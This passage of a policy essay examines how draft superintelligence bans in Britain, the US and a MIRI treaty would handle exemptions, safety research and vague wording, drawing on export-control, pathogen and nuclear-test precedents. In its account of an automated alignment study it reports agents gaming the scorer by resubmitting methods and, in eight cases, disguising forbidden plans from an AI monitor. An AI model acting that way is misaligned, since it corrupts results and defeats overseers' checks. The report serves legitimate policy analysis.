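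Scannell's reading fits the text better, since an escape is neither a sale nor a decision to use the system, but the Commission has the stronger argument about the exemption's purpose. Legislators can exempt tests because tests are supposed to stay in the laboratory, and an agent inside another company's servers has left it. The Commission could also point out that the Act does not exempt real-world testing, though that rule seems to assume a planned trial. Formal investigations may soon make the matter clearer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that they could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

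A ban on superintelligence could not safely copy this exemption, because the danger would begin before release. Drafters could require exempt tests to run on computers with no connection to the outside world. But they would have to apply that requirement only to large or highly capable models, or the ban would catch a student whose small weather program downloads the latest temperatures.

### Fundamental research in American export rules

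American export controls exempt research if it is open. They need this exemption because explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Without it, a professor might need a licence to hold a laboratory meeting with a student from China.

In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work it needed to keep secret. The Commerce Department's rules now exempt technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that researchers intend to publish. To qualify, the research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

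A university can lose the exemption by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. Universities usually treat a contract that bars foreign researchers as having the same effect. A university keeps the exemption if publication is delayed briefly so that the sponsor can apply for a patent or remove its own confidential information. The exemption covers only the results of the research, so controlled equipment or data that a sponsor supplies may still need a licence.

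These details can determine whether sharing research data is a crime. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project that came under the stricter rules for military technology. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

This test is attractive for an AI treaty because officials can apply it by reading a contract, without having to predict what a discovery will lead to. But it rewards researchers for publishing, and a published method for training AI more cheaply is available to everyone with chips. The Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017 could probably have claimed the exemption. Export controls achieve little once information is public, because they are meant to keep a technology from particular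 countries, whereas a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop anyone from using the information.

Openness has some value under a ban, because inspectors can read published papers but may never find a secret project. A treaty could reasonably exempt open research in physics, biology and medicine, where publication is unlikely to give anyone a better way to train general-purpose AI.

### How much to exempt

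Developers could use any of these exemptions to avoid a ban, and the obvious remedies would each catch some ordinary work.

| Exemption | A way to exploit it | A condition to prevent this | Ordinary work the condition would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Call a general-purpose model a medical assistant | Medicine must be the only purpose | A hospital model that also plans staff rotas |
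| Drug discovery | Develop a training method on molecules, then use it on text | The method must have no general use | Many new machine-learning methods |
| University research | Pay a university to do the work | No company funding | Cancer research with a drug company |
| Testing before release | Use the model in-house and never release it | The exemption expires after a year | A long clinical study |
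| Published research | Publish a better way to train language models | Officials must approve each paper | Nearly every conference paper |

Supporters of generous exemptions can argue that narrow exemptions would certainly delay useful medicine, while very few of the affected projects could contribute to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say people commonly believe that only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could concentrate on those people and leave cancer researchers alone. Governments would also find it much easier to sign a treaty that their hospitals and universities did not oppose.

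The argument for narrow exemptions is that a single major innovation from exempt research could defeat the purpose of the ban, and it might come with little warning from people working on something else. This would also happen more often than the past suggests. If a treaty closed down research on general-purpose AI, many of its researchers would move to drug discovery or robotics, where they could still find work and funding. Some would keep looking for general methods, so an exemption for those fields would cover much more dangerous research than is done there now.

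Drafters can avoid much of this conflict by treating the use of known methods differently from the invention of new ones. Most medical and applied work involves training a published type of model on new data, which does not make AI training more efficient. A treaty could fully exempt that work, provided that the model stayed below the computing limits and its data matched its stated purpose. Only teams that developed new training methods or model designs would have to meet further conditions. A hospital could then train a standard network on its own scans without permission, but the Evo 2 team would still need permission because it used a new design.

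## Keeping safety research legal

Safety research is the hardest work to exempt, and a pause achieves little without it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting MIRI's restrictions only after AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has had years of success. A treaty that also stopped alignment research would prevent the success its parties were waiting for.

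As written, the British and American bills would ban superintelligence permanently, not just until some condition is met, but they still depend on safety research. ControlAI's draft requires the minister to take account of new methods for measuring and reducing dangerous skills, which researchers must first develop.

Unlike most medical teams, safety researchers usually look for new ways to train or examine general-purpose models, the kind the drafters worry about. Their methods may also make those models more capable.

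### Four kinds of safety work

To train a model to follow human intent, developers commonly show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first until its answers score highly on the second. Researchers concerned about safety helped invent this technique, which proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year.

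Article VIII of MIRI's revised text restricts better training methods for general-purpose systems if those methods would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Whether Ouyang's method would have qualified depends on what capability means, since the small model knew less than the large one but was much more useful. The British draft raises a similar problem because developers would have to manage any ability that transfers to a precursor skill, and a model that follows instructions reliably will also follow them through a long cyberattack.

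Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers. Most train no large models, so the computing limits and the British rules on skills would seldom affect them, but their discoveries can help others design better models. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, mechanisms inside transformers that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same thing will follow it again. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested a rival family of designs for this ability. The existing designs failed, so the team built H3, which passed. Some of the same researchers later developed Hyena, which matched a transformer on fairly short passages with about 20 per cent less training computation. StripedHyena 2, the design behind Evo 2, is descended from Hyena.

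Article VIII would probably not have restricted the original paper, because Olsson's team supplied the idea for a test and other people did the design work. The 20 per cent saving also falls short of the "dramatic" reduction that the article mentions. But an official reviewing the paper in 2022 could not have foreseen any of this, and the next such discovery might save far more.

Other researchers test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. Asking a finished model to try would rarely violate any of the drafts. But a model that fails may succeed after more training, so a careful evaluator trains it to attack networks and then tests it again. Under the British draft, that training could count as facilitating superintelligence, even if the evaluator only wanted to warn people.

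The draft also makes it an offence to operate a superintelligence intentionally. Someone who runs a model to find out whether it is a superintelligence may be doing so. Individuals have a defence if they could not reasonably have known, but this is hard for an evaluator to claim if a worried developer called them in to check. MIRI's text restricts evaluators less, because testing is not training and Article IV lists safety evaluations among the activities that may receive an exception from the computing limits.

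Some researchers deliberately train flawed models to study how a fault arises and test ways to remove it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained language models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. The smallest model had half a billion weights and could run on a laptop.

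The British rule against rewarding behaviour that contributes to a precursor skill could catch such models, because one of those skills is persuading people to harm themselves. Bad medical advice may count as an attempt at this even if the model giving it has little skill at persuasion, and the regulations should distinguish the attempt from the skill. Roll Call lists deceiving humans among the American bill's precursor characteristics. If these characteristics are grounds for a ban regardless of a system's size, a laptop model trained to lie could be illegal. MIRI's text would not restrict that model, because it is tiny and does nothing to advance AI.

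### How closely safety scores follow capability

These examples show that the overlap exists but not how large it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured one part of it by testing whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models.

The study gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which combined its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. The study then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders were the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to rank lower on safety.

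| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
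| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, score higher on truthfulness and ethics, and announce progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

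The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Researchers often use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so that lower is better. If a model always reports confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, then

Brier score = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

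The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A model that reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. An overconfident model that reports 95 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, against 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone. A law that exempted "research on calibration" would cover work on either measure.

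The study has limits as a guide for drafters. It compares finished models and does not test whether a particular safety technique makes a given model more capable. It also leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, and its models are now old. In 2025 several of the same researchers published MASK, an honesty test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements without pressure. More knowledge does not in itself raise a model's score, and the larger models had more knowledge but were no more honest. So careful measurement can separate at least some safety properties from capability.

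### AI agents as alignment researchers

A project at Anthropic is a harder test of the drafts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using AI agents to look for ways to correct ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

In each run, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one fault. Each agent chose a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used the test questions. After approval, the agent trained a small public model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared it on a forum. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

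The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed one. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

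If the team had done this work in London under the British draft, it would have had little trouble with the precursor skills, since the agents were making models less deceptive and less inclined to seek power. But the offence of automating AI research covers work with the objective of enabling AI systems to do such research with material autonomy, which was the point of the project. The student who only uses an agent to improve a bird-song program has a defence that this team would lack. People chose the faults, the tests and the rules, but the agents chose the methods, and the monitor that approved them was not a "natural person".

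The team could still argue that its work would not make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. That argument is good for the repaired models but weaker for the system that repaired them, because its agents work towards whatever score the evaluator returns. Someone could probably replace the safety tests with programming tests and keep most of the rest, and Chen and colleagues have published the code. Under the draft's present wording, a conviction seems more likely than not. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and the team's precautions might do no more than reduce the sentence.

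To comply with the British requirement, the team would have needed a person to approve every method in advance. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 400 hours and cost roughly $60,000 at the $150 an hour that the project paid its human researchers. A company could afford this, although the agents would often be waiting. The requirement is burdensome, but there is a good reason for it, because human review might have caught some cheating. A later check found that agents had cheated in 39 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and that in eight cases an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer.

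Under MIRI's revised text the project would probably be legal, partly because it is so small. The H200 chip that the agents used has about the same top speed as an H100, so half an hour at half speed comes to

0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 1,800 = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

All 1,601 methods together would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a seventh of the monitoring threshold. This total excludes the computing needed to run the agents, but Article IV limits training.

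Article VIII is harder to apply. A method for making a model less sycophantic does not obviously increase its capabilities. The team rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but it did not reject methods that improved them, so an accepted method could have made the model more capable. The article's list of restricted research does not include automated research, but the list is not exhaustive, and an official could decide that the agent system would "materially advance toward ASI".

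Scher and colleagues would probably be wary of the system. They call a plan to rely on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be unable to solve the alignment problem, and people may be unable to trust systems that can. An official who agreed might classify the work as controlled, which would let it continue under monitoring.

The project also included an experiment closer to what the drafters fear. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it found a set of some 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. One AI system was helping to train a stronger one, but to improve its behaviour rather than its capabilities. The British definition of automated research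 does not distinguish between those aims.

### What the drafts exempt

None of the 42 sections in ControlAI's draft exempts safety research, though some of the later ones help a little. The minister would have to set up a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from disclosing accidental results. This would help a researcher whose deliberately flawed model unexpectedly became good at hacking, if the researcher had taken the prescribed precautions. It would not help the Anthropic team, because its result was intentional.

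The draft also lets inspectors, or outside experts appointed by the minister, test a company's AI systems, which gives evaluators a narrow lawful route. The inspector can forbid the company to keep the detailed results. This guards against developers training a model to pass the tests, but it might also prevent the company's safety staff from learning what went wrong.

Two other provisions would make safety research harder. When a court decides whether a developer was reckless, it must consider any extra precautions, except those "designed to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent," the development of superintelligence, so a developer would get no credit for working out how to contain a superintelligence. After a conviction, the court must order the destruction of the model's weights, data and code unless somebody needs them as evidence or for an investigation. Researchers could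 not keep a copy to learn how the system had become dangerous, though the drafters may reasonably think that keeping one would be worse.

The summary by Sanders and Casar mentions no safety exemption either. Stan reports that their pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, it would presumably stop most safety training on models above 10²⁵ operations. Afterward, developers would submit their plans before starting, so officials could approve safety projects. Some safety researchers accept this restriction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a statement supporting the bill that with superintelligence "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti.

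MIRI's Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and the exceptions in Article IV apply only to the computing limits. Safety work that does not increase capabilities needs no exemption, because Article VIII restricts only research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Work that improves safety but also increases capabilities, as Ouyang's arguably did, has no protection.

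### Ways to protect the work

A list of exempt activities, such as examining the weights of an existing model without training a new one, would work better than a list of exempt subjects, such as interpretability and honesty. A list of subjects is the simplest remedy, and researchers could easily check whether their work was exempt. But *Safetywashing* found that two benchmarks in the same field often gave opposite results, which is a good reason not to rely on subjects. In machine ethics, scores on a test of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on a test of how models behave in text adventure games fell.

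A cap on model size would protect students and most work on flawed models. It would have to apply to every model in a project, because the Anthropic agents trained models of a few billion weights but ran on one of the company's most capable systems. A cap would also limit what researchers could learn. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but they warn that some faults may first appear in the most advanced models, or be too slight in weaker ones for anyone to have written a test for them.

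Governments could confine the riskiest work to approved facilities, as they do with smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, and the World Health Organization oversees their research. A similar arrangement for AI would suit evaluators who train powerful models to attack computers, because the facility could be isolated from the outside world. It would be excessive for someone studying a public model on a laptop, and it would give the few people running the facilities a good deal of power over what everyone else could study.

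A licence is more flexible. Britain already licenses the people, places and projects involved in animal experiments. A project licence sets out a programme of work and its limits, so scientists need not ask permission for every procedure. A similar licence could have covered all 1,601 methods, on condition that the agents trained only small models, worked only on the ten faults and had a person check a sample of their proposals. The British draft could accommodate such licences fairly easily. It excludes compliance with voluntary safety codes as a defence, but not compliance with arrangements required by law. The drafters would need to add a power to grant licences and state that licensed work is not an offence.

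Publication review addresses a separate problem, that a method developed safely may be dangerous when others use it. A reviewer might let the Anthropic team publish its recipe for reducing deception but hold back the agent system. Holding it back would slow down other safety researchers, who need the code to check the results. Publication review also would not protect anyone from prosecution for doing the research, so it makes sense only as a condition of a licence.

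A sensible arrangement would leave small-model work and the study of existing weights unrestricted, require a licence for automated research and for training models in dangerous skills, and require an approved facility only for work on the most capable models. Licensing would still favour large companies, which have lawyers to handle applications, so the authority should charge universities little and decide their applications quickly.

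### Capability work under a safety label

Many supporters of a ban would resist even an exemption for safety research, because if capability research is illegal, everybody has a reason to call their work safety research. Ren and colleagues describe this happening already, without a ban. People treat a paper as safety work because a safety team wrote it, companies present capability gains as safety gains to improve their image, and researchers describe projects in terms funders like. A company that wanted to automate AI research could say it was automating alignment research, and for a while the two projects might look identical.

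But an exemption for safety research can depend on measurements instead of labels. Inspectors could test the same model before and after the new training, and withdraw the licence if it had become much better at programming, mathematics or AI research. *Safetywashing* notes that researchers have often ignored informal rules of this kind, such as holding the model constant when comparing safety methods. A licence condition would be harder to ignore.

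Such a rule could not forbid every gain. Training a model to do what people ask will usually raise its score on tests of following instructions, so a regulator who counted those tests would forbid most alignment work. Excluding them would allow some methods like Ouyang's, which made models far more useful. How much of this risk to accept depends on how soon one expects superintelligence and how much one thinks alignment research can achieve before then. Supporters of MIRI's treaty have a particular reason to accept some of it, since they want the ban to last until that research succeeds. Because some gains do not appear at small scale, they could reduce the risk by having inspectors repeat a licensed method on a larger model in an approved facility before anyone publishes the code.

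## How unclear wording changes what researchers and states do

Researchers have to decide whether their work is legal long before an inspector or a judge does. If they can't tell where a ban begins and the penalty for a mistake is heavy, many will give up lawful work near the boundary, a result lawyers call a chilling effect.

A simple inequality shows how it works. A cautious person drops a project when

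*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *L* is how bad the punishment would be and *B* is what the person gains from the project. If prison would be 2,000 times as bad as losing one research paper, a chance of punishment above 1 in 2,000 is enough to stop the work. Few scientists make this calculation, but university lawyers do something like it, and they would share the blame for a prosecution while gaining little from the paper.

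The people easiest to deter are often those the drafters worry about least. A doctoral student can change topic easily, but a company that expects to earn billions from a more capable model has a large *B* and will accept a good deal of legal risk. Clearer wording helps the student by lowering *p* for lawful work, and it can do this without reducing the penalty for forbidden work.

### Penalties and fault in the two bills

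Both national bills make *L* very large. ControlAI's draft of the UK bill allows life imprisonment, and the US bill up to 20 years, as Stan reports. In their summary of the US bill, Sanders and Casar compare that term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the summary, the bill would also impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies, which usually means dissolving them, and punish anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the rules. A team that designed its project to stay just inside the law might wonder whether that counted as circumventing it. MIRI's draft treaty leaves penalties to each state, so the same experiment could bring a fine in one country and a long sentence in another.

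How frightening a penalty is also depends on what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind. ControlAI's draft bill sets the same maximum sentence for recklessness as for intention. English criminal law normally treats people as reckless only if they knew about the risk. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers and burned down part of a shop, because they had not realised the fire might spread. The bill is stricter because it also covers someone who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same expertise would have considered it and stopped.

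The court must presume a substantial risk, without the prosecution having to prove it, if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill or was "materially connected with" one. The hospital team's model broke into 12 of 40 test systems after training, up from 8. If an expert called that improvement meaningful, the court would presume a substantial risk that the hospital was helping to develop superintelligence, even though better models were already free to download. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable team would not have gone ahead.

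It is unclear whether the hospital could rebut the presumption. The next subsection, on breaches of the required precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The presumption about risk lacks those words, and a court might conclude that the drafters omitted them on purpose.

Unclear wording also weakens the defence for individuals. They must show, among other things, that they could not reasonably have known that their activities "would or might" amount to an offence or contribute to one. If the boundary is vague, almost anybody working near it knows that the work *might* be an offence. Deleting "or might" would mostly solve this.

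The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the minister would have six months to set up the scheme for people who report their own accidental results. For up to three months, researchers could face prosecution without a safe way to come forward.

### How clear a crime has to be

Most legal systems hold that people must be able to find out in advance what the criminal law forbids. Lord Bingham restated this principle in 2005 in a case involving Harry Goldstein, who had posted a little salt to a friend as a joke about the recent anthrax scare. The salt leaked in a sorting office, and the staff evacuated the building. The House of Lords quashed Goldstein's conviction for causing a public nuisance. The judges kept the offence but narrowed it, partly so that people could know what it covered.

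British judges can interpret a vague Act of Parliament narrowly, but they cannot strike it down as American judges can. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how risky it was. The court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that ask a jury to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did.

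The British test of "substantial risk" concerns actual conduct, so it would probably survive even in an American court. But jurors would find it harder to apply to AI research than to dangerous driving, because they know what cars do and nobody has seen research lead to a superintelligence. They would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ enormously.

European human rights law allows laws to be vaguer when the defendant is a professional. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of Michel Cantoni, a French supermarket manager who had sold vitamin C and surgical spirit without a pharmacist's licence. The legal definition of a medicine was fairly loose, but the court thought that a manager could have taken advice and learned that prosecution was likely. The same reasoning would fit a large AI company with a legal department, but it would be harsh on a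 student who trains models at home.

### Gain-of-function research

Virus researchers have already had to work under a restriction whose boundaries were disputed. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air.

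The pause stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The wording had covered some useful MERS research. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines had to adapt the virus to mice, which made it more harmful to a mammal.

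Officials eventually released ten of the projects they had stopped, nearly half the total. Some of these releases may have been exceptions, which an agency could grant for work urgently needed for public health, rather than corrections of a misreading of the rule. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a system of review.

New rules in 2024 seemed to make the boundary clearer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter oversight, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the rules were "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the previous guidance, and gave the rules an A minus. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. According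 to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts quickly called the order's wording vague and overly broad.

Scientists had to act on the order before anyone had explained it. Two days after it was issued, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) asked grant holders to identify projects that might qualify and work out how to halt them safely, so that they could comply with the guidance "once established". In June, another NIH notice began the terminations and suspensions.

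By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 grants. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension. The order's definition includes making a germ resistant to useful drugs, and scientists who study drug resistance often breed resistant bacteria to see how it develops. The order can therefore cover tuberculosis research, although the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, which makes it an unlikely subject for a rule about pandemics. In a letter from 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM 2025).

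The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as changing which species a germ infects, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". It describes this as a move away from lists and towards judging risk. The policy covers any microorganism that can cause disease, and even those that spoil food, so the phrase about societal consequences has to exclude nearly all the harmless work.

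A separate category covers research that "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes. Scientists may do this work only after an independent board has reviewed it. The policy defines "has the potential" to exclude results that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". But the category's description uses "could potentially" instead, so a cautious lawyer could doubt whether the exclusion applies.

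Under these rules, a scientist's safest choice is often to study something else. Declaring a harmless project means preparing a risk assessment and then waiting about 90 days for the board. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result is much worse for the scientist, who can lose all current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Officials may treat the violation as the employer's too. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered.

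Lipsitch was less pleased this time, saying that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The microbiologists' society objected more mildly to the broad definitions, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

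The earlier suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews, which the policy gives them up to 180 days to do. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that the 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, were still on hold. Some scientists have therefore lost more than a year without learning whether the order was meant to cover their work.

These numbers record officials' actions, so they do not measure how much work scientists avoided because of a chilling effect. Nobody has published a count of the grant applications that people decided not to write. The tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence of over-inclusion and give other scientists an obvious reason for caution, but they do not show how far that caution has spread.

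One boundary in the 2026 policy is easy to apply. The funding ban does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new germs in software, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. A biologist who trains a genome model with no such entity involved can tell immediately that the ban does not apply, whether or not excluding that work was wise.

### Anthrax and Ebola under a clear list

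American rules on "select agents" instead named the germs they covered. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, Congress tightened these rules. Laboratories had to register, restrict access and submit their staff to background checks. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported a forecast that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

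In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers, authors and collaborations in anthrax and Ebola research before and after 2002. Both agents are on the list. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium outside the rules. The number of papers grew, more organisations took part, and new authors continued to enter the field. But authors also left the field faster than before, and some American anthrax researchers worked less with foreigners. The largest change was in cost, with each paper taking roughly two to five times as much funding as before.

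The rules may not explain all of that increase. The government had begun spending heavily on biodefence at the time, and a field whose funding rises suddenly usually produces fewer papers per dollar for a while, as laboratories build facilities and train newcomers. The new money probably also hid some of the harm by attracting scientists who might otherwise have avoided the paperwork. For drafters, the study still suggests that researchers will put up with an expensive rule if they can tell whether it applies to them and somebody pays for compliance.

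A clear list did not remove the fear of prosecution. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Investigators then examined the rest of his work. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges about plague, but convicted him of shipping samples to Tanzania without the right permit and of dozens of financial offences related to research contracts. He went to prison for two years. Other scientists could reasonably conclude that reporting a problem could lead to their own prosecution.

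### The tools of computer security

A precise definition can still cover people it was not meant to cover. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added controls related to "intrusion software" to target companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either extract data or make the computer run outside instructions.

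The definition of intrusion software describes spyware accurately, but it also describes the test programs that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The drafters saw part of the problem, so they controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. However, a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product usually has to explain how to exploit it so that the company can fix it. That explanation could count as controlled technology, and sending it abroad could require a licence.

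When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and shelved the proposal. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest that gave researchers prizes for revealing flaws in phones, because moving the results across borders was legally difficult. In Britain, a student of ethical hacking left some working attacks out of a published dissertation, partly because of the same controls.

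The members amended the text in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the controlled systems to those used for command and control. Researchers had identified the mistake within months, but correcting it took four years. European countries had applied the original wording since the end of 2014 with less protest, so the damage probably depended on both the wording and how officials and company lawyers interpreted it.

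Drafters of an AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake. A definition of a dangerous training method by its effect, such as making a model better at planning long tasks, may be technically exact and still cover safety researchers' work.

### What "zero yield" means

Governments read unclear wording differently from scientists because a state cannot go to prison and most states have lawyers who can defend almost any reading. A government can therefore use ambiguity to excuse its own work, as the United States tried to do in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dispute, or to accuse others.

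The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one, which matters for very small experiments. In a subcritical experiment, weapons scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. With a slightly different design, such a reaction starts and releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy before the material blows apart. During a voluntary halt to testing in 1960 and 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory ran 35 experiments of this second type, each releasing nuclear energy equal to less than half a pound of TNT. The American government did not consider them nuclear tests.

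Several nuclear powers wanted the new treaty to permit small yields, but they could not agree on how small. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would support a ban that permitted no yield at all, which became known as the zero-yield standard. The negotiators still did not write a technical definition, partly because a list of permitted experiments would have been hard to agree on and might have created loopholes.

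In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in a way consistent with the zero-yield standard. When journalists pressed him, he spoke of Russia's capability to run such tests. Two weeks later, his agency stated that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield, which Russia denied. The following year, the State Department raised concerns about China's adherence to the standard, citing digging and other activity at its test site. China rejected those concerns.

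The missing definition explains only part of this dispute. Russian and Chinese officials had repeatedly said that they accepted a complete ban, so the governments appeared to disagree about what had happened underground. Seismometers cannot detect a yield of a few pounds at a distance, and nobody can demand an inspection because the treaty has never entered into force. A written limit of four pounds would have been just as hard to check. But a definition would have forced the accuser to allege a particular fact and prevented the accused from replying that "explosion" means something else.

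Clearer wording does not stop a government that has decided to lie. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, part of the Soviet germ weapons programme, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat rather than arguing that the plant's work was lawful research, and the official story did not change until 1992. An AI treaty will therefore also need inspectors and intelligence agencies to find secret data centres.

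Ambiguity does the most harm when research is done openly. Suppose a Chinese laboratory tells inspectors about a training method that cuts the computing needed by 15 per cent, and describes the saving as too small to "materially" advance AI. American officials disagree but cannot prove that this reading is wrong, so they may let an American laboratory work on a method that saves 20 per cent. Neither government has hidden anything or clearly broken the treaty, but after a few such exchanges the treaty restricts very little. Unclear wording can also help a state that cheats, because officials caught running a secret project can argue that it was legal.

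### How much research would stop

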